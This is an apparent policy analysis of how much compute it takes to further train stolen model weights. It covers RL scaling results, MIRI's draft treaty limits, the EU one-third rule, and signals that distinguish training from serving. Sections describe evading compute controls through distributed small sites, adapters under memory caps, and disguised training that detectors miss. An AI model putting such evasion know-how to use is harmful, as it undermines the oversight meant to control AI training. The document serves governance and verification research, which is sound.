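To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the score at 16,000. The predictions matched closely. They then fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and extended it to 100,000. Three repeats of one experiment suggested a margin of error of about two percentage points for the ceiling. The runs used Nvidia's GB200, which is more than twice as fast at its peak as an H100, so the largest run was equivalent to over 200,000 H100-hours. That is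 about twice the chip time of R1-Zero's run, for a model with less than a quarter as many active parameters.

The predictions are for new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose steadily, but Khatri and colleagues didn't try to predict how far the skill would carry over to other subjects.

Some choices in the recipe change the ceiling, while others only change how fast the model approaches it. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one version of the recipe. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final score. Letting some chips generate new attempts while others update the weights, as Cursor did, mostly saved time. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, beat the smaller model's score with a sixth of the RL compute.

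A training method that does well in a short trial can still level off at a lower performance than other methods in a long run. A thief who relied on a few short trials could therefore choose the wrong method, although anyone can now read which methods worked well in long runs.

Pre-training affects the ceiling too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that in its smallest models, with 20 million parameters, the RL ceiling was higher when the model had seen more text beforehand. Cursor likewise found that continued pre-training improved performance after RL. A thief whose RL run has levelled off might therefore have to go back to pre-training, which takes many more tokens.

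### Dividing the budget between tasks and attempts

An RL budget is a number of attempts, and a team can divide it in different ways:

attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × updates

R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts were 32 × 16 × 10,400. With 512 attempts per problem, the same budget would have paid for 325 updates.

Khatri and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, keeping the total per update fixed, and found that it made almost no difference. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried 8 to 2,048 attempts per problem and found that the number can matter a lot. They used about 120,000 H200-hours on three models with four to eight billion parameters.

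The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off, at 512 for problems that the main model already solved 30 to 60% of the time. The best number was lower for problems that the model solved at most one time in 16. Many of those were so hard that even hundreds of attempts produced no success to learn from, so the compute was more useful for extra updates on problems where the model had begun to succeed.

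The extra attempts made the model more reliable on the easier problems, so that it got the same problem right every time. On the hard ones, they helped it find rare solutions and solve problems it had always failed before.

The number of training problems limited how much compute the run could use. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With 500, it stopped improving at 256 attempts, and at 512 the model began to overfit, getting better at the training problems but worse at new ones. A thief with plenty of chips but few training problems would soon reach this limit.

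Cheng and colleagues count attempts, but an attempt takes more compute on a larger model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) instead counts FLOP, with separate counts for generating attempts, updating the weights and scoring. The same FLOP budget allows fewer attempts or updates on a larger model. The reference model has 32 billion active parameters, so each token requires about four and a half times as many FLOP as on a seven-billion-parameter model like the main one in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

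### Ord's argument that RL is an expensive way to buy ability

Developers can use more compute to train a reasoning model with RL, and users can use more to let it think for longer. Ord compares the two using charts that OpenAI published with o1. Thinking for 100 times as long raised o1's AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Both curves are close to straight lines on a logarithmic compute axis, and the RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

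OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a roughly similar trend. Over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, the score rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. On other tests, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. So by Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much RL compute improves scores about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

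He also argues that much of the benefit of RL comes from those longer answers. His example is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he assumes is a reasoning version of an earlier Claude. At the same answer length, it was only slightly better than its predecessor. Most of its gain came from using about 30 times as many tokens productively, which the earlier model couldn't do. Epoch AI compared the same two models and attributed the gain about equally to training and to longer thinking. The estimates differ partly because the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the old one even with extended thinking switched off, and Epoch AI counted the benefit of that extra length as training.

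Scaling up RL was still good value while RL was a tiny part of the total training cost. If o1's RL added 1% to the cost of pre-training and o3's added 10%, a tenfold increase in RL raised the total by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expects one or two more tenfold increases before RL becomes too expensive to scale further.

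According to Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), a model late in pre-training can still learn about 3 bits from each token, but it learns at most 1 bit from a whole RL attempt marked right or wrong, and an attempt can run to millions of tokens. This would explain why RL takes so much compute, but not why its returns diminish faster. Learning less per token by a fixed factor would move the whole line to the right without making it flatter. The line would flatten if attempts got longer during training, as they did with R1-Zero.

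Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this. Longer thinking is often cheaper for tasks the model can already solve that way. RL also makes some tasks possible that the older model couldn't do with any amount of thinking, though largely, as Ord argues, by letting the model use longer answers well. Those new tasks are the only gain from RL that a thief couldn't get by running the stolen model for longer.

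Epoch AI disagrees with Ord on two points:

- The 10,000-fold figure comes from a handful of points on OpenAI's charts, and better methods can change the slope. ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of DeepSeek's method, although at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used.
- The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year, so expensive answers don't stay expensive.

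The falling cost helps a thief less than it helps an ordinary customer. Part of the drop comes from faster chips and better software, which a thief can also use. The rest comes from newer models that need fewer or cheaper tokens, which doesn't help a thief who has only the old model.

Ord's exact figures are uncertain, especially his extrapolation that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL. It relies on a conversion between training and thinking time that comes partly from research on board games. The general pattern has better support. Both the straight lines in OpenAI's charts and the S-shaped curve imply that each further gain on the same kind of task takes several times as much compute as the last.

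### What a thief would have to add

Suppose a thief steals a model the size of the reference model whose developer has spent as much on RL as on pre-training, about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. The thief inherits that RL with the weights. To bring the total to ten times as much, the thief would have to add nine times as much again:

9 × 5.9 × 10²⁴ ≈ 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 5 to 20% utilisation, this much reinforcement learning takes 74 to 300 million H100-hours and costs between $110 million and $890 million. By Ord's rule, it would improve the model about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. A thief who runs the model on 16 chips could get the same improvement by adding 32 more. The training would only be cheaper for someone who kept more than 4,000 H100s busy running the model for a year. This comparison only applies to work the model could do by thinking longer.

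A small run would barely improve this model on the same kinds of task. Repeating R1-Zero's run, at 1 or 2 × 10²² FLOP, would increase the model's RL compute by 0.2 to 0.3%. At 15.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, its score would rise by one or two hundredths of a percentage point. The same run raised R1-Zero's AIME score by more than 60 points, starting from a base model without large-scale RL.

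All of this assumes that the thief keeps training the model on the same kinds of tasks the developer used. Khatri and colleagues' curve applies to one model and one set of training problems, and a new set has its own starting score and ceiling. If the developer has neglected a subject, the model may still be near the bottom of the curve for that subject, where gains take little compute.

There is some reason to expect such gaps. Ord suggests that RL gives a model great depth in the subjects its developer trains it on but does little for others. Similarly, DeepMind found that training its game-playing systems on one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Epoch AI's data is evidence of broader gains, since reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on about 90% of the tests it looked at. The exceptions included writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken.

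Fiction is also hard for a program to score, which may be why RL has done little for it. A thief would have the same problem. A thief could improve the model with less compute in subjects where answers are easy to check but the developer has not trained the model, or has deliberately limited its ability.

In such a subject, a run might need a million attempts, about a fifth as many as R1-Zero made. At 10,000 tokens each, these attempts would take 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP on the reference model. That is 4,500 to 18,000 H100-hours, which would cost $7,000 to $54,000. A cluster of 256 H100s could finish in one to three days. Tasks that take 100,000 tokens per attempt, such as long programming sessions, would cost at least ten times as much.

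Whether a million attempts is enough depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that the thief would want several thousand problems, including many the model can already solve some of the time. When they trained a model only on problems it had always failed, it lost much of its ability on easier ones. Adding easier problems prevented most of that loss.

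### Whether a thief can skip the experiments

These estimates cover one successful run. If a thief had to experiment as much as the companies that Denain and Wu studied, that run would be a small part of the total compute. The main evidence that a company following the leaders can skip many experiments is that MiniMax spent 22.6% of its research compute budget on final runs, a relatively high share.

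That evidence is weaker than it looks because, by Denain and Wu's uncertain estimate, around 40% of MiniMax's final training compute went into a single video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share spent on final runs falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's 12.3%. This is a lower bound because the calculation still counts research spending on Hailuo. Even so, each company spent more than $100 million in about a year on compute for things other than final runs, although both could read the leaders' publications and train on data from stronger models.

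A thief has less to discover than MiniMax and Z.ai did. Those companies were developing whole families of models, including the pre-training, which has already been done for stolen weights. RL methods are also increasingly public. Khatri and colleagues' largest run took at most a quarter of their GPU-hours, and much of the rest went on comparing recipes. A team that uses their recipe doesn't have to repeat all those comparisons. They also published their code for fitting the curve, so a team can predict how a run will turn out and stop a bad one halfway.

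Tuning the method to the stolen model is harder to avoid. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open model with 32 billion parameters, describes running every stage of post-training several times with different settings. Its developers say this was necessary because there is too little theory to predict the best settings for a given base model. Post-training took about nine days, and repeatedly testing the partly trained model used a noticeable part of the compute. A thief would have to do the same kind of work on a model whose developer had not published its settings or mistakes.

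A competent team using published methods might plausibly need twice the compute of the final run, which would cover five trials at a tenth of the full length and one serious attempt that fails halfway. This is a guess, and a team new to large-scale RL could easily need several times more. The estimate also leaves out the work of building and checking new tasks, which published methods don't replace. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of suitable training data was one reason OpenAI didn't give GPT-5 more post-training.

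## Two rules that limit or count further training: MIRI's draft agreement and the EU's guidelines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has proposed fixed limits on further training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out these limits in a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The European Union instead compares the compute used for further training with the compute used for the original training to decide who has a developer's legal duties.

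The treaty is a draft, and MIRI writes that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. The EU's guidelines interpret a law already in force.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

| FLOP in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Above 10²² | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²³ | Ban on post-training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban on all training |

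The draft treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, even if the method is continued pre-training. The 10²³ FLOP limit would apply regardless of who owns the weights, so it would cover a thief as well as a company like Cursor. Using 8-bit arithmetic wouldn't lower the count, because each 8-bit operation counts as a full FLOP.

Under the draft agreement, people could keep running existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 models above that level in mid-2025. They think nobody could stop people from using the many that have public weights, but that governments could stop large modifications.

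To enforce the limits, governments would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. They can also comfortably run the reference model at 8 bits per weight, so a thief could run a stolen model of that size on a cluster that needs no registration.

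MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of numbers. The team chose to limit FLOP because developers can estimate it before a run begins. The team would rather limit what models can do, but developers can measure that only after training, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a dangerous model, so the team set the ban below the compute of many leading models. That also leaves room for better training methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. The monitoring limit is high enough that hobbyists wouldn't break it by accident. These reasons support a low limit, but they don't explain why the post-training limit is 10²³ FLOP.

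MIRI admits that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The draft therefore relies partly on small clusters being too slow to do much harm.

### How long sixteen chips would take

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues get the same result by assuming 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. An H100's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so their assumption gives the same speed as 16-bit training at 100% utilisation.

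The table shows how long the same chips would take at lower speeds.

| Limit | At MIRI's assumed speed | At 40% of 16-bit peak | At 10% of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | 7 days | 18 days | 73 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 73 days | 6 months | 2 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (general ban) | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |

The last column is probably closest for a stolen model the size of the reference model. Workshop Labs reached 11% of peak when it trained adapters for a model of this size on a single server. NVIDIA's benchmark of full training works out to about 18%, but it used 256 chips with fast connections between them.

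MIRI says a 730-day run would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected. But that is how long an unregistered cluster would take to reach the general ban's compute threshold at peak speed. A thief with finished weights would reach the post-training ban's threshold in a tenth of that time. At 40% of peak speed, this would take half a year. At 10%, it would take two years, and the stolen model would probably be out of date by then.

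A useful run can also be much smaller than 10²³ FLOP. A million attempts at tasks the developer had neglected would take an estimated 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP on the reference model (see the previous section). Sixteen H100s could do that in 12 to 47 days at the usual utilisation for reinforcement learning (RL), and the run would need no approval.

### What fits in their memory

Memory restricts a small cluster more than speed does. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, but ordinary full fine-tuning of the reference model takes 16,600 GB, 13 times as much. Even Applied Compute's method, which moves most of the training state into the servers' ordinary memory, keeps the 16-bit weights on the chips, and these alone would take up 2,080 GB. A team could also keep the weights in the servers' memory and load them onto the chips piece by piece, but training would be even slower.

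Training an adapter takes only eight H100s, so an unregistered cluster of this kind could train adapters for a stolen trillion-parameter model but could hardly change all of its weights. That limitation matters less if adapters work as well in large RL runs as Thinking Machines predicts.

The original draft counts only computing speed, and some chips have far more memory than an H100 at the same speed. Sixteen H200s, for example, stay within the limit and hold 2,256 GB, which would be enough for the reference model's 16-bit weights.

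### Training spread over many small sites

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a developer could get around the cluster limit by training one model at many small sites connected over the internet. In the basic method, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites average their changes. The draft already forbids this, because chips that work together over a network count as one cluster. But an inspector who found one small site might not be able to prove it belonged to a larger operation.

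Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator from published experiments. It predicts that a well-funded developer could pass every existing or proposed compute limit this way. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP over ordinary broadband would cost about three times as much as in a single data centre. Efficiency falls as sites are added, and reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take billions of dollars of hardware.

The prediction goes well beyond what anyone has tried. The largest published run of this kind trained a 72-billion-parameter model with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the simulator's main efficiency figures come from models with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. Rahman considers the general result robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough training text and is willing to train for up to two years.

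Rahman proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, however slow its chips are. This would cut the largest model an unregistered site could train from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and would pay roughly 50% more to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), an earlier summary of the work, gives a near doubling of the cost. The full paper's lower figure is probably better because it is more recent and applies to a specific amount of training.

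The proposal targets pre-training, in which a developer can choose a model small enough for each site. Because a stolen model's size is already set, a thief would have to split the reference model across many sites to train all its weights, which the simulator treats as a further loss of efficiency. The memory limit would therefore hinder full fine-tuning of a large stolen model at least as much as it hinders pre-training.

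The proposed limit would do little to prevent adapter training. Workshop Labs used a server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 GB of accelerator memory, just below the limit. The limit also excludes the servers' ordinary memory, where the KTransformers developers kept most of their model. Rahman also considers fine-tuning and RL easier to spread over several sites than pre-training. Cursor generated coding sessions at scattered sites, which supports his view for RL.

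A memory limit forces an evader to run more sites, each of which needs chips, money and people, but it wouldn't catch anyone by itself. Rahman expects most detection to come from whistleblowers, chip registries, financial investigations and short-notice inspections. A thief training an adapter on one small cluster would leave far less evidence for these methods to detect.

### The EU's one-third rule

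The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count them as the provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

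The rule applies only to those who train someone else's model further. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that if the original developer does so, the result is legally still the same model. So DeepSeek didn't become the provider of a new model by turning V3-Base into R1, however much compute it used.

A modifier who crosses the threshold mainly has to document the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one counts as having it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

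The rule does not stop anyone from training a model, and a thief is unlikely to file documents with the Commission. But it is useful as a regulator's published judgement of how much further training it takes to produce a new model.

Some modifiers can't know or estimate the original compute. For them, the guidelines set a fallback limit:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the Act's 10²⁵ threshold, if the original model has systemic risk
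- 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't, a third of the 10²³ that the Commission itself chose as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose

The fallback values can differ a lot from a third of a model's actual training compute. The reference model's pre-training took about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of which is 2 × 10²⁴. If nobody could estimate its training compute and the model didn't count as having systemic risk, the fallback value would be 60 times lower. The gap is smaller for a large closed model. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which Rahman cites, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a third of that is 2.2 × 10²⁵, nearly seven times its fallback value.

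An earlier draft of the guidelines set a fixed limit of around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for modifiers, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. R1-Zero's RL used three to six times that much compute. The Commission defends a relative limit on the grounds that training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

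### An adapter, R1 and Composer under each rule

The table applies both rules to four jobs. R1-Zero's training is treated as if someone other than DeepSeek had done it, because the EU's rule wouldn't otherwise apply. The adapter and continued pre-training jobs are the ones estimated earlier for the reference model.

| Job | FLOP | MIRI's draft | Share of original compute | EU's one-third rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
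| Adapter, 100 million tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | No approval needed | 0.0002% | Below |
| R1-Zero's RL | 1–2 × 10²² | Approval and monitoring | about 0.5% | Below |
| Continued pre-training, 1 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | Ban | 3% | Below |
| Composer 2 | 0.9–1.8 × 10²⁵ | Ban | 150–300% | Above |

The two rules give the same result for the adapter, which is far below both thresholds, and for Composer 2, which is far above them. Cursor used at least 90 times as much compute on Composer 2 as MIRI's draft would allow. That compute is also several times the EU's one-third threshold, however one reads Cursor's statement about it.

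MIRI's draft would ban the trillion-token job, while the EU's rule would treat it as a minor change. For the reference model, the same is true of any further training between 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and this range widens as models grow. An outsider could use 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to further train GPT-5 before crossing the EU's threshold, which is 220 times MIRI's limit. A threshold that rises with the original model's compute makes sense for sharing out paperwork fairly. It makes less sense as a safeguard against theft, because the more compute went into the stolen model, the more further training would fall below the threshold.

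A fixed limit has the opposite problem, because it allows less training on larger models. On the reference model, 10²³ FLOP is enough for full training on about 520 billion tokens, but on a model with three times as many active parameters, it is enough for only a third as many. Developers of large models would find that unfair, but it suits MIRI, which worries most about the strongest models.

A fixed limit should also be easier to check, since an inspector needs only the compute of the new run. For a relative limit, the inspector also needs the compute of the original training, which most developers of closed models don't disclose. For Composer, the relative limit should be easier to check, because Cursor published its share of the compute but not the number of FLOP.

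Outside estimates can be wrong by enough to change whether a run appears to break the limit. Epoch AI first estimated that R1-Zero's RL took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have been six times the limit above which MIRI's draft agreement bans post-training. By DeepSeek's later account, the run used at most a fifth of that limit. An inspector with access to the chips would know much more than Epoch AI did, but a government judging a foreign developer's run from outside could easily make the same mistake.

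### Objections to counting FLOP after pre-training

R1-Zero shows how poorly FLOP can measure what training does to a model. DeepSeek turned a base model into a strong reasoner with about 0.5% of the base model's training compute. Most people would call that a significant change in capabilities, but the compute used is far below the EU's threshold. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and says it will always need to assess individual cases, so it could still treat a smaller modification as significant. It also says that few modifications currently meet the threshold and that it chose the threshold mainly with future modifications in mind.

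MIRI, too, lists the uncertain effect of post-training among the weaknesses of FLOP limits. Its draft would compensate by restricting research into better training methods. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only approved techniques, and the treaty's technical body could lower the limits for 30 days without waiting for governments to agree. These measures would slow the discovery of more efficient methods, but those already published, such as R1's, would still be known.

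Copying another model's reasoning takes even less compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of V3-Base on worked examples took roughly 2 to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, below MIRI's monitoring limit, so anyone with a good base model could do something similar without approval. MIRI could reply that its main aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and copying doesn't take a model far beyond the one it learned from. Going further by RL alone would be much harder to do under the limit. In the previous section's example, adding nine times as much RL to a reference-sized frontier model would take 530 times the permitted FLOP.

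The draft agreement also leaves unclear how to count FLOP. MIRI's definitions set the limit for each run and don't specify whether several runs on the same model add up. If they don't, a developer could train in ten stages of 9 × 10²² FLOP and stay within the rules. The definitions include RL but don't specify whether the FLOP used to generate attempts count. For a run like R1-Zero's, updating the weights accounts for only 60% of the FLOP, so including generation could raise the total by a factor of 1.7. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting needs more work, and the draft leaves many details to annexes. These gaps look fixable, unlike the weak link between FLOP and ability.

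Enforcement is harder to fix. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post announcing a paper on verification, suggests that every such policy may have a "breakdown point" below which training runs are too small to police. MIRI's doubts about 16-chip clusters suggest that its draft may already be close to that point. Raising the limits would make violations easier to detect but would permit more dangerous training. MIRI chose to give ease of monitoring little weight, arguing that a limit set too high could fail catastrophically, while one set too low would mainly deprive the world of some useful AI.

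A limit on training also does not prevent the use of a stolen model that is already dangerous. Its new owner can run it without further training and give it more computing time on hard tasks. Scher and colleagues accept that once such a model exists, governments would need more invasive measures to control running models as well as training them. Their draft avoids those measures by assuming that today's models are safe enough to keep using. It would let data centres keep running them under supervision, so inspectors would need to be able to distinguish that work from training.

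## Whether training can be told from ordinary use by its outward signs

Scher and colleagues propose a monitoring scheme that starts by working out whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one. Reinforcement learning (RL) blurs the distinction because it does both. It runs the model to generate attempts, and it also updates the model's weights. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) calls the generation work "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment".

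What an observer can check depends on their access. A cloud provider can read the counters on the chips it rents out and measure traffic on its own network. An inspector on site can also attach meters that the operator doesn't control. An outsider, such as the electricity supplier or an internet carrier, sees only what enters and leaves the site. A thief who owns the chips has no cloud provider and is unlikely to admit an inspector, so most of these signs are useful only on rented or registered hardware.

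### How RL divides its work between chips

*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) compares several ways to arrange chips for reinforcement learning. The same chips can alternate between generating text and updating the model's weights, as in R1-Zero's training, or each task can have its own group of chips. The two groups may wait for each other or, as in Cursor's system, work at the same time.

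Generation usually takes most of the time in RL training. In the runs described in *History Rhymes* (2025), with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, it took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. In Morrison and colleagues' measurements of Olmo 3's training, generation used 87% of the energy in the stages specific to the larger reasoning model, whose attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

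When answers are shorter, RL can use a larger share of its chips to update the model and a smaller share to generate answers. Sharma and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and in some of their tests four times as many chips updated the model as generated answers. A verifier therefore can't recognise RL by a fixed ratio between the two groups of chips.

### The rhythm of power draw

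During pre-training, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange their results. Power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange, so the whole site's power rises and falls regularly, roughly once a second. Serving doesn't produce this pattern, because the servers add and remove users' requests at every step and the mix of work keeps changing.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows the beat in a site's power draw even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would still produce about three false alarms a day at a site doing no training, so the paper also tests a way to combine evidence over many hours. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, far more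 than billing requires. An inspector could fit one to the site's supply cable.

The main weakness of this result is that it relies on simulated data, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real site. Some legitimate work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, may also show a regular pattern.

Measured power use also differs between training and serving. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) found that power drops sharply whenever a fine-tuning job pauses to save its progress, while during steady serving it swings as the model alternates between reading prompts and writing replies. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a data centre's power supply has about 3% to spare during training, when the servers' power use peaks together, and about 21% during serving.

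RL on shared chips should have a much slower rhythm. R1-Zero's cycle lasted 18 minutes on average. Power would probably fall gradually towards the end of the generating phase, as more chips finished writing their answers. In *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of that phase. The updates would then follow in a short burst. If R1-Zero's chips ran at 25% utilisation while updating, each of the cycle's 16 updates took four to seven seconds, for a total of one to two minutes.

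Kimpson and colleagues searched only for beats of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so their method would probably miss both the long cycle and the updates within it. They say a verifier could extend the search to slower beats, but their simulation doesn't include RL, so it can't show how well that would work.

If generation and updating run at the same time on separate chips, the long cycle largely disappears from the site's total power draw, but the two groups of chips can still draw different amounts. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues estimate that the generating chips drew about 600 watts each and the updating chips only 130 to 220 watts, because the updating chips spent about three quarters of the time waiting for attempts. An inspector who checked only the busiest chips would therefore have missed the ones updating the model.

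The level of power is also a poor guide. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) found that chips usually draw much less than their rated power when language models generate text, because memory speed limits the work. The 600 watts for Olmo 3 is fairly close to an H100's limit of 700. Ordinary cost-cutting can change the level too. Sharma and colleagues saved up to 28% of the energy per token, with almost no loss of speed, by reducing the chips' clock speeds separately for generation and updating.

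### Traffic between chips

In pre-training, the chips must combine their results before each change to the weights, so all of them exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals. In serving, almost all of the exchange is among chips that share one copy of the model, and a copy of the reference model can run on as few as eight or sixteen chips. RL generation follows the same pattern as serving, except that every copy receives new weights after an update. RL's weight updates involve the same kind of exchange as pre-training, but often among fewer chips and with long pauses.

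A cloud provider can measure traffic between its servers, and an inspector could tap the network cables. Neither could identify training from the number of chips exchanging data alone, because a large service may spread one copy of a model over many chips for efficiency.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) provides some evidence that traffic between chips helps distinguish training from ordinary use. Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise training on servers with up to eight chips, but their classifier still recognised at least 99.6% of it. They attribute this partly to the distinctive exchanges between chips. The counters they list don't measure the fast links between chips directly, so the classifier presumably picked up side effects such as pauses in computation.

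### Traffic leaving the site

Pre-training at a single site needs little outside traffic. The 15.5 trillion tokens used for Kimi K2 come to about 62 TB of plain text, which a developer can copy to the site before training starts. A public service exchanges prompts and replies with its users all day, usually more when they are awake. But a thief running a stolen model for a small group would produce very little such traffic.

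RL within one site also needs little outside traffic, but generating tokens at a separate site creates a lot. The table gives rough averages for two servers that generate a billion tokens a day. It uses Fireworks AI's figure for the size of a weight update and the earlier estimate for Cursor's record of which parts of the model processed each token.

| Traffic | Megabits per second |
|---|---|
| Text of the replies, at 4 bytes per token | 0.4 |
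| Record of the parts used, at 1 KB per token | about 90 |
| New weights, at 20 GiB every ten minutes | about 290 |

An internet carrier could see these volumes even if encryption hid the contents. A small site receiving weight updates would move far more data than one serving text. The gap shrinks at larger sites, because their machines can share one download of the new weights. At about 12,000 chips, the text of the replies alone would match the weight updates in volume.

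The record of which parts of the model were used would stand out at a site of any size, since it grows with the number of tokens. But not every model or training method needs this record, and compression would shrink it. Adapter updates are also much smaller than full ones. An adapter with a billion weights takes 2 GB at 16 bits per weight, about a tenth of the size of the update in the table. Backups or video can also produce as much traffic as RL, so a carrier would have grounds to suspect training but could not prove it.

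### Memory

Full training takes far more memory in total than running the same model, but the difference is hard to see on a single chip. Serving software commonly reserves most of the free memory for conversations, so a chip can look nearly full in either case.

Changes over time are more informative. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier measures how much memory use rises in the first 30 seconds and how soon it levels off. It ignores the absolute amount when separating training from serving, which should make it less dependent on model size or chip type.

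When RL generation runs on separate chips from updating, it fills their memory with weights and conversations, just as serving does. When the two share chips, the software may have to move models in and out of memory between phases, as DeepSeek's did. Memory use would then rise and fall with every cycle, and there is no obvious reason for this to happen in pre-training or steady serving. This might be one of the clearest signs of RL on shared chips, but only someone who can read the chips' counters would see it. Adapter training would hardly show in memory use, because it adds so little to what the model already takes up.

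### Measurements on individual chips

Nvidia's chips have counters that continuously report power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Reading the counters doesn't slow the chip or reveal the model's weights or data. A cloud provider checking its own machines can trust the readings more than an inspector checking an operator's machines, because an operator who controls the software could report false values.

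Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The probe measured the current ten million times a second while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier learned from labelled examples of training, serving and other work.

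Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but checked whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared. The verifier first records the declared work and then flags anything that looks different. This method needs no examples of training, but an alarm shows only that the work is undeclared, and that work could be a scientific calculation rather than training.

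| Study | Signal | Hardware | Result for training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to the chip | One H200 | 97% accuracy in sorting training, serving and other work | 48–88% detected, 98–100% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters | One to eight chips of nine types | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from other work | 43–87% detected |
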